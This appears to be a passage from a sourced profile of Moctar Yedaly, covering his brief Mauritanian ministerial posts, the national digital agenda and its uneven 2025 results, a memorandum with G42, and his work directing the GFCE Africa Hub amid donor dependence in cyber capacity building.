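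The Africa Center for Strategic Studies mistakenly dates Yedaly's time as minister from 2021. Mauritania created its digital ministry in May 2021, the same month the GFCE announced that it had appointed Yedaly. When the minister, Abdel Aziz Ould Dahi, left in the spring of 2022, Yedaly did not replace him.

### Five months at equipment and transport

President Mohamed Ould Ghazouani changed his government at the end of March 2022, a week after criticising its inaction. Financial Afrik counted 15 departures and quoted the presidency's new secretary-general on bringing in "new blood". Cheikh El Kebir Ould Moulaye Taher, until then governor of the central bank, became digital minister. Yedaly, who appears in Mauritanian records as Moctar or Moktar Ahmed Yedaly, became minister of equipment and transport, although his whole career had been in telecommunications.

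In that post, Yedaly co-signed a decree that allowed the government to entrust fuel imports to a supplier of its choice for up to nine months. The government was then negotiating with oil companies to restore normal supplies. A committee under the prime minister, which included the transport minister, would approve the supplier, settle the financing and remove obstacles to deliveries. Journal Officiel de la République Islamique de Mauritanie (2022) published the decree on 30 June, with the signatures of Yedaly, the prime minister and the ministers of economic affairs and finance. As a signatory, Yedaly shared responsibility for the measure, but this doesn't establish that he proposed it.

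In a reshuffle on 6 September 2022, Yedaly replaced Moulaye Taher at the digital ministry and Nany Ould Chrougha took over equipment and transport. The transport ministry's *Décret fixant les attributions du Ministre de l'Equipement et des Transports* (2023) cites a decree of that date. Yedaly kept the digital portfolio until the government ended on 3 July 2023.

### The digital agenda he inherited

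The ministry, known by its French initials as MTNIMA, already had a plan dating from June 2022, three months before Yedaly arrived. Officials prepared the *Agenda National de Transformation Numérique 2022-2025* (2022) with ESCWA, the UN commission for Western Asia, drawing on a July 2021 consultation with more than 400 participants. It contained 77 projects in 25 initiatives, at a cost of €353 million. Foreign development partners were to pay 65 per cent and the state 19 per cent, with private companies and public-private partnerships covering the rest.

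Three quarters of the money was for infrastructure. Mauritania had one submarine cable, which made it vulnerable to a single break, and a second was due in 2023. The plan would also double the country's 4,000-kilometre fibre backbone, the main long-distance network. Construction of a national data centre had already started, and the ministry wanted a private cloud for government, a digital identity for citizens and a national cybersecurity agency. Cybersecurity and public awareness received about 1 per cent of the budget, although Mauritania ranked only about 130th in the ITU's 2020 cybersecurity index.

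Yedaly therefore inherited the goals, the budget and most of the projects, and had to carry them out. During his term, the ministry (MTNIMA) also issued the *Rapport national du développement numérique des pays arabes* (2022), an analysis of the country's digital situation, and Mauritania ratified the Malabo Convention.

The ministry later evaluated the agenda in MTNIMA's *Agenda national de transformation numérique 2022-2025* (2025), dated October 2025. By then the portfolio had grown to 81 projects. The ministry had raised only €127.9 million, or 36.2 per cent of the budget, and used €103.3 million of it. The results were uneven:

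| Measure | Starting point | Target for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre backbone | 4,000 km | 8,000 km | 9,145 km |
| 4G coverage | 31% | 75% | 86% |
| Public bodies on the government network | 80 | 192 | 350 |
| Use of mobile payment | 8% | 25% | 24% |
| People using the internet | 25% | 65% | 37.4% |
| Formal digital jobs | 2,852 | 8,556 | 3,988 |
| Officially recognised start-ups | 0 | 200 | 0 |

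Mauritania built networks faster than planned, but far fewer people than expected used them or found work through them. The ministry missed all six of its headline targets. It slightly overstates its results by counting as successes the two it came closest to meeting, mobile payment and a higher place in an international index of digital readiness.

Security did worse than the networks. Of the €3.7 million planned for it, the ministry had raised nearly 72 per cent but used only about 7 per cent, or roughly €270,000. Work on the digital identity had not started because it depends on a public key infrastructure, a system of digital certificates used to verify identities, which had not been started either. The ministry now expects to need 39 months: six for the certificates, nine for the identity, twelve for a hub through which government databases can exchange information, and twelve more to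 expand the services.

The evaluation covers more than three years and has no separate figures for Yedaly's ten months. This evidence is not enough to credit him with the backbone or blame him for the missing certificates, since several ministers worked on both.

### The memorandum with G42

Yedaly's most visible initiative as digital minister was a memorandum of understanding with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. He signed it on 31 May 2023 at GITEX Africa, a trade fair in Marrakech. Thomas Pramotedham, chief executive of G42's listed subsidiary Presight, signed for the group. Ranjan (2023) reported in *MTNIMA and G42 Sign an MoU to Help Mauritania's Digital Transformation Journey* that the two sides agreed to work on the national data centre, a "sovereign" cloud and the wider digital programme, and to train Mauritanian specialists. Another subsidiary, G42 Cloud, was to take part.

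A sovereign cloud keeps a government's data under its own jurisdiction, whereas a government that uses a commercial cloud rents storage and computing power, often on machines in another country. "Building a national cloud will certainly enhance our national sovereignty," Yedaly said. But if a foreign company runs the machines and controls access to them, the state may keep its data at home and still depend on outsiders. Ranjan's report does not cover who would own or run the system, what it would cost or when it would open.

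In his statement, Pramotedham promised to use cloud computing, the analysis of large datasets and artificial intelligence for "inclusive growth", but he named no AI product or project for Mauritania. Ranjan does not list AI among the areas of cooperation.

The memorandum's main subjects, the data centre and the cloud, were already in the agenda of June 2022. The ministry had also signed three memoranda with other partners at Expo Dubai in January 2022, before Yedaly joined the government, according to MTNIMA's *Communiqué de presse* (2022). With G42, Yedaly was looking for a partner to carry out projects he had inherited.

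It is unclear what came of the signing. The government ended 33 days later, so his successor would have had to conclude any contract. In October 2025 the data centre was still not operational, and public-private partnerships had raised none of the infrastructure money expected from them. The ministry's evaluation does not mention G42, so it does not show whether the company did any work in Mauritania.

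### The GFCE's project with the African Union

Yedaly returned to the GFCE in July 2023, the month he left the government. The GFCE's members include both donors and recipients of cybersecurity help. Donors can easily pay for the same training course twice while another need goes unmet. At the 2021 session, Yedaly said that reducing such duplication was one of the organisation's aims.

The GFCE had first tried this in Africa through its joint project with the African Union. The Gates Foundation funded the project, which ran from October 2020 to October 2022. Koyabe's team asked each state what it most needed. It also asked governments to nominate at least three experts each, who formed the Africa Cyber Experts (ACE) community. The project also included online courses, called knowledge modules, which DiploFoundation, a training organisation, developed with African policymakers.

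GFCE's *Africa Cyber Expert (ACE) Community Consultation Meeting* (2021) reports that by November 2021 the project team had contacted 54 states, 23 of which had nominated experts. More than 25 African organisations had joined a committee to coordinate the work. Most states prioritised awareness and skills, along with computer emergency response teams (CERTs), the specialists who help a country's institutions contain an attack and recover from it. Twenty-seven experts from 16 countries, including one from Mauritania, attended the meeting in The Hague. Yedaly is not on the list of participants. He oversaw the GFCE's Africa programme at the time, but Koyabe headed this project.

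### How the Africa Hub works

The GFCE launched its Africa Hub at a conference in Accra, Ghana, on 29 and 30 November 2023, with Yedaly as director. The Hub took over the relationships that the joint project had built. According to Sessionize, a site for conference speakers, the Hub is meant to be a central place for organisations in the field to share knowledge and resources.

A government without a CERT first has to work out what it lacks, perhaps the legal authority for a team, trained staff or equipment, and the Hub can help with that. The government can then ask the GFCE's Clearing House for money or technical help. The GFCE looks for a suitable donor or specialist organisation, and can consult Cybil, an online catalogue of past and present projects, to see who has worked in the country before. If a partner comes forward, it agrees the project with the government. The Hub depends on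 both the government and the partner at every stage. It cannot oblige a donor to pay, and a request may go unanswered if nobody is interested.

The Hub says it works with over 50 organisations and that the ACE community has more than 300 active members, about ten times the number of experts at the 2021 meeting. Members helped write a continental agenda for cyber capacity building and introduce the knowledge modules. These figures measure the size of the network. The number of requests the Hub has received or matched with a donor would be a better test of its usefulness, but the GFCE's Africa page does not give it. The page lists three staff: Yedaly, Dominic Sepenu as regional liaison officer, and Koyabe as senior adviser.

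Several agreements extend the network. The GFCE announced a memorandum with the African Capacity Building Foundation in April 2024 and a partnership with AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, that November. Yedaly had met one of the agency's directors, Amine Idriss Adoum, in Johannesburg on 1 November. The partnership announcement (GFCE, 2024) promises to set up CERTs, find lasting funding and involve Africa more in international cybersecurity work. It estimates that cyber threats cost the continent $4 billion a year, but gives no source, and it does not specify a budget, a deadline or which country will come first. In March 2025, the GFCE signed a memorandum with EU CyberNet, a European Union network of cybersecurity experts.

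### Dependence on donors

Some people close to the GFCE have sharply criticised this kind of work. At the session Yedaly chaired in 2021, Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo, vice-chair of the African Union's cybersecurity expert group, complained that many outside partners bring their own agendas and transplant ideas that suited Europe. She warned that cooperation must not turn into "digital dependence", and said that because of colonial history some governments distrust Western help even when they need it. She praised the GFCE for asking states what they wanted, but criticised African governments for, in her view, building little capacity of their own.

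Koyabe said rigid funding can waste money. A donor pays to assess whether a country is ready for a CERT, but not to build one. By the time the country finds money to build it, the assessment is out of date and has to be repeated. Political turnover does similar damage. Koyabe had worked on one project that dealt with four ministers in four years, each of whom changed how things were done. Ministers changed even faster at Mauritania's digital ministry, where Yedaly was at least the third in its first sixteen months.

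Its digital agenda relied on foreign partners for most of its funding. In the programme for health, education, farming and similar sectors, the evaluators put this dependence at 89 per cent and called it a critical risk. They recommended more private investment and a protected fund for running costs, which donors are often reluctant to cover.

The problem has since become more urgent. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation* (2025) reports that Tobias Thiel of GIZ, Germany's development agency, asked at an African Union meeting in June 2025 how digital work could continue as international budgets shrank. Adil Suleiman of the African Union Commission, who chaired the meeting, replied that African states should pay more and bring in private companies. Koyabe's proposal for a session at the 2026 African Internet Governance Forum,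 Sessionize's *Sustainable Cyber Capacity Building in Africa*, describes cyber capacity building in Africa as "heavily project-based, donor-dependent, fragmented across initiatives". Koyabe also has a stake in the matter outside the GFCE, since Sessionize's *Dr Martin Koyabe* lists him as a founding partner of Africa Cyber Expertise, a consortium of specialists that has the same initials as the GFCE's experts' community but is separate from it.

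The 2026 proposal has two main remedies. Governments would give cybersecurity its own line in the national budget, so that a team's salaries do not end with a grant. They would also use blended finance, in which public funders or donors take on part of the risk to attract private investors. In 2021 Koyabe had suggested a third remedy, that CERTs sell services such as forensic investigation to banks and other companies.

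A budget line is the most dependable of these because a CERT needs staff every year, but it competes with schools and hospitals for the same money. Selling services could work in a country with many large companies, but it might raise little in a small economy. A team that depends on fees may also help paying customers before a rural clinic. Blended finance suits projects that earn income, such as data centres, better than training police officers or drafting laws.

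### Statements since 2024 and present post

Yedaly has long agreed with part of this criticism. In 2021 he told Ifeanyi-Ajufo that "the definition of the needs by Africans for Africans" was important. When he announced the partnership with AUDA-NEPAD in 2024, he promised "sustainable, locally driven solutions" but did not say who would pay for them.

His fullest published remarks of recent years come from a workshop at the African Development Bank on 22 November 2024. They are reported in GFCE (2024), a news item in which his own organisation summarises the event, so the wording may not be his. He distinguished between a cyber threat, which is a danger, and a cyber risk, which combines the likelihood of that danger with the harm it would do. For example, a criminal group that locks up hospital records threatens every hospital, but the risk is greater for one without backups. According to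 the summary, executives should also quantify such risks, and dedicated teams should study attackers and their methods.

It recommends that organisations use artificial intelligence and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to prepare for future challenges. It gives no example and does not discuss attackers' use of the same tools, which Koyabe's 2026 proposal includes under "AI-driven risk". This two-year-old recommendation is weak evidence of Yedaly's views on AI.

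The same news item, which the GFCE posted in December 2024, is the latest dated source that confirms him as Africa Hub director. His undated profile at the Internet Governance Forum also calls him the GFCE's director for the African region, but still lists him in the "Government" group of participants. He has not returned to the Mauritanian cabinet. The list of 10 October 2026 in Tahalil's *La Secrétaire générale de la Présidence annonce la composition du nouveau gouvernement* (2026) names Ahmed Salem Ould Béda as digital minister and does not include Yedaly. He is probably still at the GFCE.
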